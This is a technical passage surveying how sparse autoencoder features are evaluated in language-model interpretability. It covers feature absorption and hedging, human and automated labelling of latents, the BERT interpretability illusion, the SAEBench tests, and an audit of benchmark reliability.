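The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly. If the probe gets 1,000 S words right, the S latents miss 200 of them, and 60 of those pass the last step, the rate is 6%. No single latent clearly accounts for the other 140 misses.

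Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with a lower L0, so changing the width or sparsity can reduce absorption, but no tested setting eliminated it. The rate varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

These rates are probably too low, because the procedure misses cases where several latents represent the feature together or where the main latent still fires weakly. Chanin and colleagues produced weak firing in a toy model by letting the strength of the general feature vary. The general latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were present at full strength, and it turned off when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. The procedure also stops working after about layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B,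 because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt, and changes at the original word have little effect.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and report that a range of values would work about as well. Later researchers have kept some of these thresholds. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same 0.03 threshold and counts a latent as representing a first letter only if its F1 is above 0.4.

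### Splitting and hedging

The first step of the procedure separates absorption from ordinary feature splitting. One SAE had a latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Using both raised F1 by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01. This splitting isn't necessarily a fault, since both latents are easy to label and a researcher may want the distinction. Absorption is more harmful because the exceptions look arbitrary, and a researcher can't find them by looking at the examples on which a latent fires.

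Wider SAEs have more absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows why using a narrow one creates a different error. An SAE with too few latents for two correlated features can mix them in one latent, much as it does when L0 is too low. The paper calls this hedging.

The demonstration used two features at right angles and an SAE with a single latent. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs, and the second occurred only on a fifth of those. The latent learned the first feature plus about a quarter as much of the second. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the mixture doesn't make the latent fire more often. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent again included a negative component. When they were independent, the latent was correct, but the decoder's bias absorbed the second feature's average.

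To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its direction should lose that part. They compared each old direction with the same direction in a copy that trained equally long without new latents. With δᵢ as the difference for latent i, the hedging degree is

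h = (1/L) Σ (‖projection of δᵢ onto the new latents‖ − ‖projection of δᵢ onto random latents‖),

where L is the number of old latents. They used decoder directions because absorption of a new, more specific feature should change the old latent's encoder and leave its decoder direction alone.

Among SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents tested on Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater at 4,096 latents and below, and no SAE had zero hedging. L0 affected hedging much less than width did. The measure is still a proxy, since nobody knows which features the old directions should have represented, but its dependence on width matches the toy model's prediction.

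Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their smallest dictionary has to work without the more specific latents. But that dictionary is a very narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging, as in the earlier example where an inner "animal" latent also contained some "dog". Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging. They improved the balance by adjusting how much each dictionary's loss counts, but did not eliminate either error.

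### Whether the variables are the model's own

A supervised dictionary contains the variables a researcher chose. An SAE whose features differ from those variables may still provide an equally accurate description. Makelov and colleagues accept that imposing their variables is a central limitation, and in the 2024 preprint they compare the risk to "judging a fish by its ability to climb a tree".

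The best defence of the chosen variables is that the supervised dictionary built from them has to pass the same tests of approximation and control as the sparse autoencoders. Variables that look natural can fail these tests, as the dictionary based on the first, second and third names did. In the successful dictionary, a few strong interactions between directions also explained how the heads allocate attention, and these interactions mostly matched the known mechanism.

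However, more than one choice of variables can pass. Makelov and colleagues built another dictionary with separate directions for "Mary, when the indirect object comes first" and "Mary, when it comes second", and likewise for the subject. Its reconstructions were almost identical to the original ones. An SAE with such latents would be equally accurate, but a limit of two changes would put it at a disadvantage, because changing the order while keeping both names would require removing two latents and adding two. The limit doesn't explain the standard SAEs' poor results, though, because allowing more changes helped them only slightly.

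The objection is weaker for the first-letter task. Removing the S direction from latent 1085 eliminated the latent's effect on the answer, so the model uses this direction for "short" as it does for other S words. A researcher who relies on latent 6510 to find S words would still need a list of its exceptions, even if the SAE's latents together describe "short" correctly and only the label "starts with S" is wrong. Chanin and colleagues could compile such a list only because they already knew how the words were spelled.

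## Judging features by reading them

Most latents have no known set of answers, like the alphabet, to check them against. Instead, a researcher usually reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly, looks for something they share, writes a short label such as "legal contracts", and rates how well the label fits. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no metric more than this kind of human judgment. Many later scores are designed to approximate it with less human effort.

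### A rating by hand

Bricken and colleagues used such a rating to compare the latents of their 4,096-latent SAE with the neurons of the same one-layer model. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, did all the rating without knowing which units were latents and which were neurons.

The team wanted to avoid judging a unit only by its strongest examples, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one clear meaning at the top of their range. They therefore divided the range of each unit, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples evenly from all of them. Jermyn formed one interpretation of the whole unit and then scored the intervals separately against it:

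| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident are you in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the strongly activating tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the next tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some of those next tokens don't fit, do their effects differ clearly in size from the others? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, because the one-point question only matters when the score for next tokens is less than perfect.

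Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score for latents was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median score for neurons was 0, which meant he couldn't come up with a hypothesis about what the neuron did.

A gap that large is unlikely to depend on the details of the rubric. Some of the points also come from the latent's effect on the next token, which was not used to train the SAE. But the only rater was an author, so it is unclear how much another reader would have agreed. The team also left out 460 latents that never fired or fired on fewer than one example in a million, and they had found almost none of the very rare ones interpretable. The result is therefore good evidence that the typical latent that fires reasonably often is easier to read than a neuron, but weaker evidence about how many latents mean what their labels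 suggest.

The intervals mattered because labels fitted strong activations better than weak ones. For example, Bricken and colleagues used a program to check a latent for Arabic script. Of all the tokens on which the latent fired, 81% were Arabic. The share was 98% when its value was above 5 and 25% when it was barely active. Someone who read only the strongest examples would have seen almost nothing but Arabic. Bricken and colleagues suggest that weak, inconsistent firing could mean that a latent's direction is at a slight angle to the correct one.

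### Choices behind a label

Two careful readers can label the same latent differently if they see different examples. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, where a language model wrote the labels. Labels based only on the strongest activations were concise and specific but often didn't cover weaker ones. When the model was given examples from every tenth of the activation range, some of its labels became too broad to mean much.

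Readers also have to decide how broad a label should be. A blog post by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, discusses a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers every case where the latent fires, but also many where it doesn't. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" avoids those errors but misses the cases with "won't". The right label is easy to write here, but for a latent that fires on most legal contracts and a few insurance letters, it is much less clear whether the letters belong in the label or are mistakes.

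What counts as a mistake can depend on how generous the reader is. Bricken and colleagues tested a latent for DNA against a program that looked for strings of the letters A, C, G and T. They found that the latent was nearly always right when the two disagreed. For example, it fired on sequences containing spaces, which the program missed. It also fired on punctuation just before a sequence. They counted this in the latent's favour, even though punctuation is not DNA, because turning the latent off made the model worse at predicting the DNA that followed.

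A similar program for base64 had a correlation of only 0.38 with the base64 latent. Bricken and colleagues thought this was mostly because the program was too broad, since it also picked up hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. Here and in the DNA case, they kept the latent and questioned the definition. That was reasonable, and for DNA separate evidence supported it, but very few latents will fail if a reader can always revise the definition.

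### An illusion in BERT

The choice of texts can also completely change what a unit appears to mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model from Google that represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and read the sentences that gave it the highest values.

Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. Those from online novels described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each set would have suggested a clear label, but the three labels would have been different.

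To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values for a neuron, some contained the sentences furthest along a random direction, and some contained random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not how they had been chosen.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
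|---|---|---|
| Highest values for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 14% | 38% |

The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets, so most of the patterns, though real properties of the sentences, were not what the neuron represented in general. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of the model. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be close to each other and to share a subject. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ between datasets. Differences between annotators also contributed, as one recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions.

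SAE latents should be less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons. Every neuron has a value for every sentence, so it has ten top sentences even in a dataset with nothing relevant to it. A latent is zero on most texts and may not fire at all if the dataset contains nothing relevant. But a researcher could then easily mistake a working latent for a dead one. When Paulo and colleagues ran a Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 131,000 latents on ten million tokens of web text, 15% of the latents never fired. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

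BERT also had some directions that kept their meaning across datasets. In all four datasets, certain words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rose, and this happened far more often than expected by chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend checking an interpretation on several datasets rather than giving up on reading examples.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

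Careful reading is expensive. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) planned a crowdsourced study of neurons in vision models with three raters and 180 inputs per neuron. It cost about $2.20 per explanation, so checking a million explanations would cost $2.2 million. The expected error in the measured correlation was still 20–25%.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the work to GPT-4 instead. They applied a method called simulation to the neurons of GPT-2:

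1. Show GPT-4 some texts on which a neuron fires, along with the neuron's values, and ask for a short explanation.
2. Give GPT-4 this explanation and ask it to predict the neuron's value at each token of a text.
3. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real values.

Suppose a latent has the values 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2 on the words "We won't stop or quit". Given the label "'stop' after a negative", the judge predicts 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, even though the label misses one of the two words the latent fires on. The strong activation dominates the score, so weak activations can contradict a label without lowering its score much.

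OpenAI's summary of the study reports that over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Bau Lab, a research group that reviewed the study, reports an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. It also notes that larger models simulated neurons better than smaller ones, but still worse than people did.

A high score doesn't show what a neuron does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could count sentences. The label "full stops" would get the same score in both cases. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, later tested GPT-4's explanations more strictly. They checked whether each neuron fired on all the texts its explanation covered and no others, and whether it influenced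 how the model used the concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect.

Bricken and colleagues applied simulation to SAE latents using Anthropic's Claude. Claude saw 49 examples when it wrote a label and up to 60 new ones when it predicted the latent's values. Its predictions were much better for latents than for neurons, which agrees with Jermyn's ratings. They also asked Claude to use the same labels to judge which next tokens a latent or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

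Simulation needs a prediction for every token, which makes it slow. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of the information about such a sparse latent lies in whether it fires at all, so a label should work as a yes-or-no classifier. Two of their scores have become common:

- In detection, the judge reads a label and a passage and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, the passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether these are the tokens on which the latent fires.

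Fuzzing and detection scores can reveal different faults. For example, a latent might fire on the word "the" only in physics texts but be labeled "the word 'the'". The label may score well in fuzzing, because the judge can reject any passage in which another word is marked. But it is almost useless in detection, because nearly every English passage contains "the".

A latent can have a clear meaning and still score poorly. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that made the model write words about reputation when they increased its activation. The texts that activated it had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. For latents like this, they added a score based on effects. The model writes text with and without the increased activation, and the score measures how much more likely the judge finds the label after reading the altered text.

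### Agreement between people and models

An automated score meant to replace human readers should agree with them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested for this agreement using a task that needs no written label. They argue that people can understand a pattern without being able to put it into a few words, and that a bad label can make a good latent look bad.

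In intruder detection, a judge sees five short passages. Four activate the same latent to a similar degree. The fifth does not activate that latent but does activate another one. The judge must pick the odd one out, and random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

The researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a model with only 135 million parameters. They were right 65% of the time on average and 78% on the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

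Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the latents much as the human judges did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. This is about as high as one could hope for, since two people who judged a smaller set of 40 latents had a correlation of 0.87 with each other. Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one of them and 0.69 with the other, though each latent had only three to five questions. Smaller judges did worse. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human ones. People generally found the latents easier to understand than the models did, so the models apparently weren't relying on patterns too obscure for people to see.

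Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs much less compute. A small model turns each passage into a vector, and a latent scores well if the passages that activate it lie closer to each other than to the rest. These scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores, probably because each vector reflects the passage as a whole and depends little on the token where the latent fires.

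These results support using a strong language model in place of a human reader for this task, but they don't show that either is right about what the language model under study represents. In the BERT experiment, both annotators found a pattern for 82% of the random directions, so people can agree on a pattern that the choice of texts created. Intruder detection is also fairly easy to pass. The odd passage usually concerns something quite different, so the other four need to resemble each other only loosely. A latent that fires on only half of all French recipes could also get a perfect score, because the judge never sees the other half.

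A much harder test is to run the language model with predicted latent values in place of the real ones. If the labels accurately described what the latents do, the model should still work well. Paulo and Belrose report that an earlier attempt at this had mostly negative results.

### Ninety percent accuracy for a rare latent

Detection usually uses similar numbers of passages that activate the latent and passages that don't, because a random sample would contain hardly any activating passages. This balance makes labels look much more precise than they are.

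Suppose that a latent fires on 0.1% of texts, and that a judge given the latent's label correctly classifies 90% of the texts on which it fires and 90% of those on which it doesn't. On a test set of 50 texts of each kind, the judge classifies 90 of the 100 correctly. Of the 50 texts that the judge says activate the latent, 45 do.

Now apply the same label to 100,000 ordinary texts. The latent fires on 100 of them, and the judge picks out 90 of these. It also wrongly picks out 10% of the other 99,900, which is 9,990 texts. The share of the chosen texts that activate the latent is

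90 / (90 + 9,990) = 0.9%.

The accuracy is still 90%, but more than 99% of the texts that fit the label do not activate the latent. Many latents are rarer than this. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical latent activates on less than 0.01% of contexts. At that rate, less than 0.1% of the texts that fit the label would activate the latent.

A better score on the same test might not help much. For half of the texts the judge chooses as fitting the label to activate the latent, the judge could wrongly choose only 0.09% of the texts that don't activate it. A test with 50 non-activating texts can't measure an error rate that low. If the true rate were 0.5%, the judge would make no mistakes on those 50 texts about 78% of the time, yet only about 15% of the texts it chose from ordinary text would activate the latent.

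Whether this matters depends on how a researcher uses the label. When the latent in the example fires, the label fits 90% of the time, so it is a good guide to what a firing means. But the latent stays off for more than 99% of the texts that fit the label. If the label is "plans to deceive the user", a researcher who sees no firing on a text has almost no evidence that the text involves no such plan.

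Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for the unbalanced sample by giving each example the weight it would have in ordinary text. Nearly all the weight then went to random texts on which the latent was off. Even a low rate of false alarms ruined a label's score, and many latents scored close to zero. But a label could also score well if it led Claude to predict zero almost everywhere. Bricken and colleagues kept the unweighted score as their main measure. Reporting the rates of false alarms and misses separately, along with how often the latent fires, would avoid both problems.

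### Sensitivity

When a latent fails to fire on texts that fit its label, the label may be too broad, or the latent may miss cases that it should cover. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate these possibilities by leaving out the label and defining a latent's sensitivity as the probability that the latent fires on texts similar to those that already activate it.

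To measure a latent's sensitivity, Tian and colleagues collect 15 passages that activate it, most of them the strongest examples. They show these to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new passages of the same kind. If the examples all mention watermelons, the new passages should too. The sensitivity score is the share of new passages on which the latent fires, so a latent that fires on seven of the ten scores 0.7. When Tian and colleagues added an automatically written label to the prompt, the new passages activated the latent less often, which they think happened because the labels were sometimes too general.

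They applied the method to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Most latents scored well. But of the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the latents that looked easiest to interpret missed at least half of the new passages.

GPT-4.1-mini might have written poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues checked 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a latent. Human judges, who didn't know where each passage came from, rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate the latent. Most of the failures were therefore due to the latents rather than to poor imitation, unless the latents depend on some detail of the original passages that both GPT-4.1-mini and the judges missed.

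Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. The latent for words that start with S, which did not fire on "short", would score lower here if the new passages included that word. Tian and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing the right variable in advance, but it also doesn't identify the cause of a failure.

Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.85–0.87 with about a million latents, compared with 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in all seven SAE designs they tested at smaller sizes, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were meant to avoid such problems. Among SAEs of the same size, those with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity.

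The true averages could be quite different, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out many latents. They excluded those that fired too rarely to provide 15 passages and those that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. This removed 51% of the latents they sampled from the smaller Gemma Scope SAEs and 79% of those from the largest. The results therefore apply to fairly common latents that need little context. A latent for something like a plan that develops over a long conversation would probably have been excluded.

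### What reading adds

The main advantage of automated scores is that other researchers can repeat them. With the same judge, prompts and examples, a second team can score a different SAE and compare the results, which it couldn't easily do with Jermyn's ratings. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labeling a million latents with their method would cost about $200. But a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, and even SAEs trained on networks with random weights can score highly.

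Unlike tests that start from known variables, reading by a person or a model can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. In one of their larger SAEs, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics. They had not expected this, and a list of features written beforehand would probably not have included it.

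Bricken and colleagues considered two explanations for latents that fire on "the" in physics texts. The sparsity penalty might have merged "the" and "physics", which the language model represents separately. Or the model might represent the combination itself, because this helps it predict the next word. With separate features, it could only add a boost for words that often follow "the" to a boost for words common in physics. With a combined feature, it could boost exactly the nouns that follow "the" in a physics text. The researchers think the second explanation is at least partly right. Reading more of the texts on which the latents fire can't show which explanation is right, because the texts would look the same in either case.

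## The SAEBench suite and its audit

Most researchers who proposed a new kind of SAE compared it with older ones on reconstruction at a given L0, which can improve while the latents get worse. With no list of true features to check against, Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench from eight partial tests, each for a property that SAE users care about. They applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on identical data for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They advise against averaging the eight scores, because any weighting would be arbitrary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls SAEBench the standard SAE benchmark.

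The suite includes loss recovered and an automated interpretation score based on detection, which uses 14 passages per latent. Ten of the 14 are random, so a judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.71.

SAEBench also has a new version of the absorption test, which measures how much of a probe's direction each latent contributes. If the main latents for S contribute 1 unit of the S direction on some word and other latents contribute 3, the word's absorption score is 3/4. Unlike the original test, this one works in late layers and counts partial absorption. For the unlearning test, Karvonen and colleagues force latents that fire mainly on biology texts to negative values. They measure how many questions about dangerous biology the model gets wrong while it still answers at least 99% of unrelated questions correctly.

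### Sparse probing

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can identify a labelled concept, such as whether a text is in French. Karvonen and colleagues average each latent's value over a text, choose the k latents whose averages differ most between French texts and others, and train a probe on those latents alone.

Suppose one latent averages 2.1 on French texts and 0.1 on the rest, and no other latent has as large a difference. With k = 1, the probe can use only this latent. If the latent is high on 450 of 500 French test texts and on 25 of 500 others, the probe's accuracy is (450 + 475) / 1,000 = 0.925.

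The original version has 35 tasks from five datasets, which cover languages, programming languages, professions, product reviews and news topics. SAEBench now also has a version with 113 datasets, based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues, which chooses each probe's settings more carefully. A high score in either version means that a few latents capture the concept, but they may be no better at classifying it than an ordinary probe. Feature splitting lowers the score, since an SAE with one perfect latent for French law and another for French cooking would do badly at k = 1.

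### RAVEL

RAVEL tests whether a researcher can change one fact about something without changing other facts about it. *RAVEL* (2024) introduced the test to compare five families of interpretability methods on Llama2-7B. Karvonen and colleagues use it to evaluate SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with facts about cities and Nobel laureates.

For example, the researchers might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still predicting that people there speak French. They encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copy some latent values from Tokyo to Paris, and put the decoded result back into the model. They use labelled examples to learn which latents to copy. The cause score is the share of edits that change the country as intended, and the isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes alone. The RAVEL score is the average of the two, so scores of 0.70 and 0.74 give 0.72.

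Copying nothing would score about 0.5, because the cause score would be 0 and the isolation score would be near 1, provided that the SAE's reconstruction preserved the model's answers. A method that used labels to learn its own directions reached 0.87, so most of the useful range lies between 0.5 and 0.87.

### Deleting latents from a classifier

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced two tests that set latents to zero and measure the effect on a classifier. These tests are stricter than checking whether changing latents alters a model's behaviour. Changing a few latents can alter behaviour even if a concept is spread over many, but setting latents to zero removes the concept completely only if the researcher has found all the latents that represent it.

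Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with short biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier that learns to tell the professions apart from these texts will rely partly on gender. The researchers delete the N latents most relevant to gender and test the classifier on biographies of men and women in both professions. If the SAE has separate latents for gender and profession, accuracy should rise. The score is

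SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_unbiased − A_before),

where A_unbiased is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If the biased classifier gets 65% right, the unbiased one 95%, and the biased one 77% after the deletion, then SCR is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.4.

SCR automates a procedure in which a person chose which latents to delete. The 2024 version had a language model choose them, while SAEBench selects them by calculating how much each latent contributes to a probe for gender.

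Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classes, such as accountants, architects and attorneys, with a probe for each. The researchers delete the N latents most relevant to one class. The accuracy of that class's probe should fall, and the others should stay the same:

TPP = average fall for the targeted class − average fall for the other classes.

If deleting the attorney latents lowers the attorney probe from 0.95 to 0.70 and the other probes by 0.03 on average, the attorney class contributes 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22.

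### Different scores, different winners

Karvonen and colleagues mainly found that SAEs can rank differently on reconstruction than on the other scores. Among SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK recovered the most loss at an L0 below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealed and ReLU. Although the Matryoshka SAEs were fifth on reconstruction, they generally did best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP in the usual range of L0, and were best or nearly best on sparse probing. The ReLU SAEs, which were last on reconstruction, had the highest scores of any SAEs on sparse probing with one latent when their L0 was above 200.

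Increasing SAE size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretation. It also worsened absorption for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and lowered SCR for most designs other than Matryoshka. The best L0 varied by test. Labels were often more accurate at a low L0, while TPP and RAVEL results were better above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50–150 as a compromise.

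Not all of these rankings carried over to the smaller model, Pythia-160M. The Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR there, perhaps because the model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that some scores are noisy and that sparse probing scores fall in a narrow range. Before using a ranking, a researcher needs to know how large a difference in scores has to be to be meaningful.

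### Running the same test five times

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, audited SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretation and both versions of sparse probing. Chanin first ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. Only the random seed changed, so any difference between runs came from the test itself.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
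|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Probing, original version, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
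| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies when a researcher runs a test once on each of two SAEs. If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of s√2. With s known exactly, a difference would have to exceed 1.96 times this value to be significant at the 95% level. But Chanin estimated s from only five runs, so the right multiplier is 2.776, from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom:

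smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

The smallest reliable difference for probing with 113 datasets and five latents is 3.93 × 0.002, or about 0.008, so a gap of 0.005 between two SAEs is no reason to prefer either. For SCR with 500 latents deleted, it is 3.93 × 0.022, or about 0.086. For TPP with 50 latents deleted, it is nearly as large as the average score.

Repeating the test reduces the smallest reliable difference. With S runs on each SAE, Chanin's formula for this difference multiplies s by √(2/S) and by the t value for 2S − 2 degrees of freedom, which gives 2.27s for three runs and 1.46s for five. Chanin gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula. With three runs, the smallest reliable difference for SCR with 500 deletions would be about 0.05.

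RAVEL's score is surprisingly stable given how much its two parts vary. The cause score had a standard deviation of 0.019 and the isolation score 0.018. If the two varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but it was only 0.001. So the runs that changed the intended fact more often must also have disturbed other facts more often, and the two effects nearly cancelled.

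These thresholds also leave out the variation from retraining an SAE. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports results for an SAE trained five times on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The standard deviation was 0.002 for probing with 113 datasets and five latents, and 0.009 for RAVEL. The RAVEL figure is about nine times what Chanin found by repeating the test without retraining, though the comparison is rough because the SAEs and their training data differed. Still, a gap of 0.01 on RAVEL could reflect a real difference between two particular SAEs without showing which design is better.

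### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them repeatedly during training. Most scores rose, but with ten latents deleted, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. With 50 or more latents deleted, both SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs. A researcher who relied on the falling scores would conclude that more training had made the SAEs worse.

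Karvonen and colleagues had reported that scores rose on average during training, but they tracked TopK and ReLU SAEs, and their training runs were a third as long.

Chanin considers a score that falls during training a clear warning sign, but the fall doesn't prove that the test is flawed. Training optimizes an SAE for reconstruction and sparsity, which could make it worse in other ways. For example, Karvonen and colleagues observed that absorption increases with training. If a concept spreads over more latents, deleting a fixed number of them will remove less of it, and the lower SCR score would reflect a real decline in the SAE. To find out whether the SAE is getting worse or the test is flawed, a researcher needs SAEs whose quality is known.

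### Comparing scores with known features

For this, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, the synthetic activations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, using five designs at seven values of L0, and created synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A probing task might be to detect feature 1,347, for instance. He then checked whether each test ranked the SAEs in the same order as their MCC. In the table, 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

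| Test | Fewest latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 deleted) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP for features the SAEs have no room for | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 deleted) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, but it did not reliably separate good SAEs from better ones. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

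TPP with ten deletions had no relation to MCC. It tracked MCC more closely on tasks built from features too rare to be among the 4,096 that Chanin assumed the SAEs would learn. Those tasks were meant as a control, where a good score should have had little relation to SAE quality.

SCR with ten deletions ranked the trained SAEs about as well as sparse probing did. Chanin also built a perfect SAE, with the 4,096 most common features as its directions and their exact strengths as its latent values, but SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 deletions, better SAEs tended to get lower scores.

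The score itself may be at fault, because SCR always deletes the same number of latents. The perfect SAE has exactly one latent for each feature, so deleting ten latents to remove one feature also removes nine others, which the classifier may need. An SAE that spreads the feature over several latents would lose fewer other features.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey that discusses the audit, notes that the perfect SAE lacks most of the features. This doesn't explain its low SCR rank, because every SCR task used features that the SAE contains.

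Karvonen and colleagues focused on deleting 20 latents. They warned that 500 is more than a person could examine, and found that their comparisons between designs broke down at that number. The worst failures in the audit therefore occur at a setting that few researchers should use. The results with ten deletions are still a good reason not to choose an SAE by its TPP or SCR score, and Chanin recommends against using either test. He also found that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changed how often the synthetic features occurred or how much their strengths varied. Each of these figures comes from only five trained SAEs, so part of that range could be chance.

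Another of Chanin's checks reveals a weakness in the tests he prefers. He shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that its latents fired as before but had the wrong directions. SCR fell from 0.21 to zero and RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29. Scores for automated interpretation and both versions of sparse probing didn't change, because these tests use only the latents' activations. Sparse probing can track MCC in ordinary SAEs, presumably because SAEs that fire correctly also tend to have good directions, but it can't detect when an SAE's directions are wrong.

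### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers often want to compare small changes to one design. Chanin therefore trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many smaller dictionaries they used at each training step. He trained each version three times and tested it at nine points during training, which gave 108 values for every score. He then divided the variance of each score into three parts:

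share due to version = V_version / (V_version + V_run + V_time).

V_version is the variance between the averages of the four versions, V_run is the variance between training runs of the same version, and V_time is the variance within a run. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

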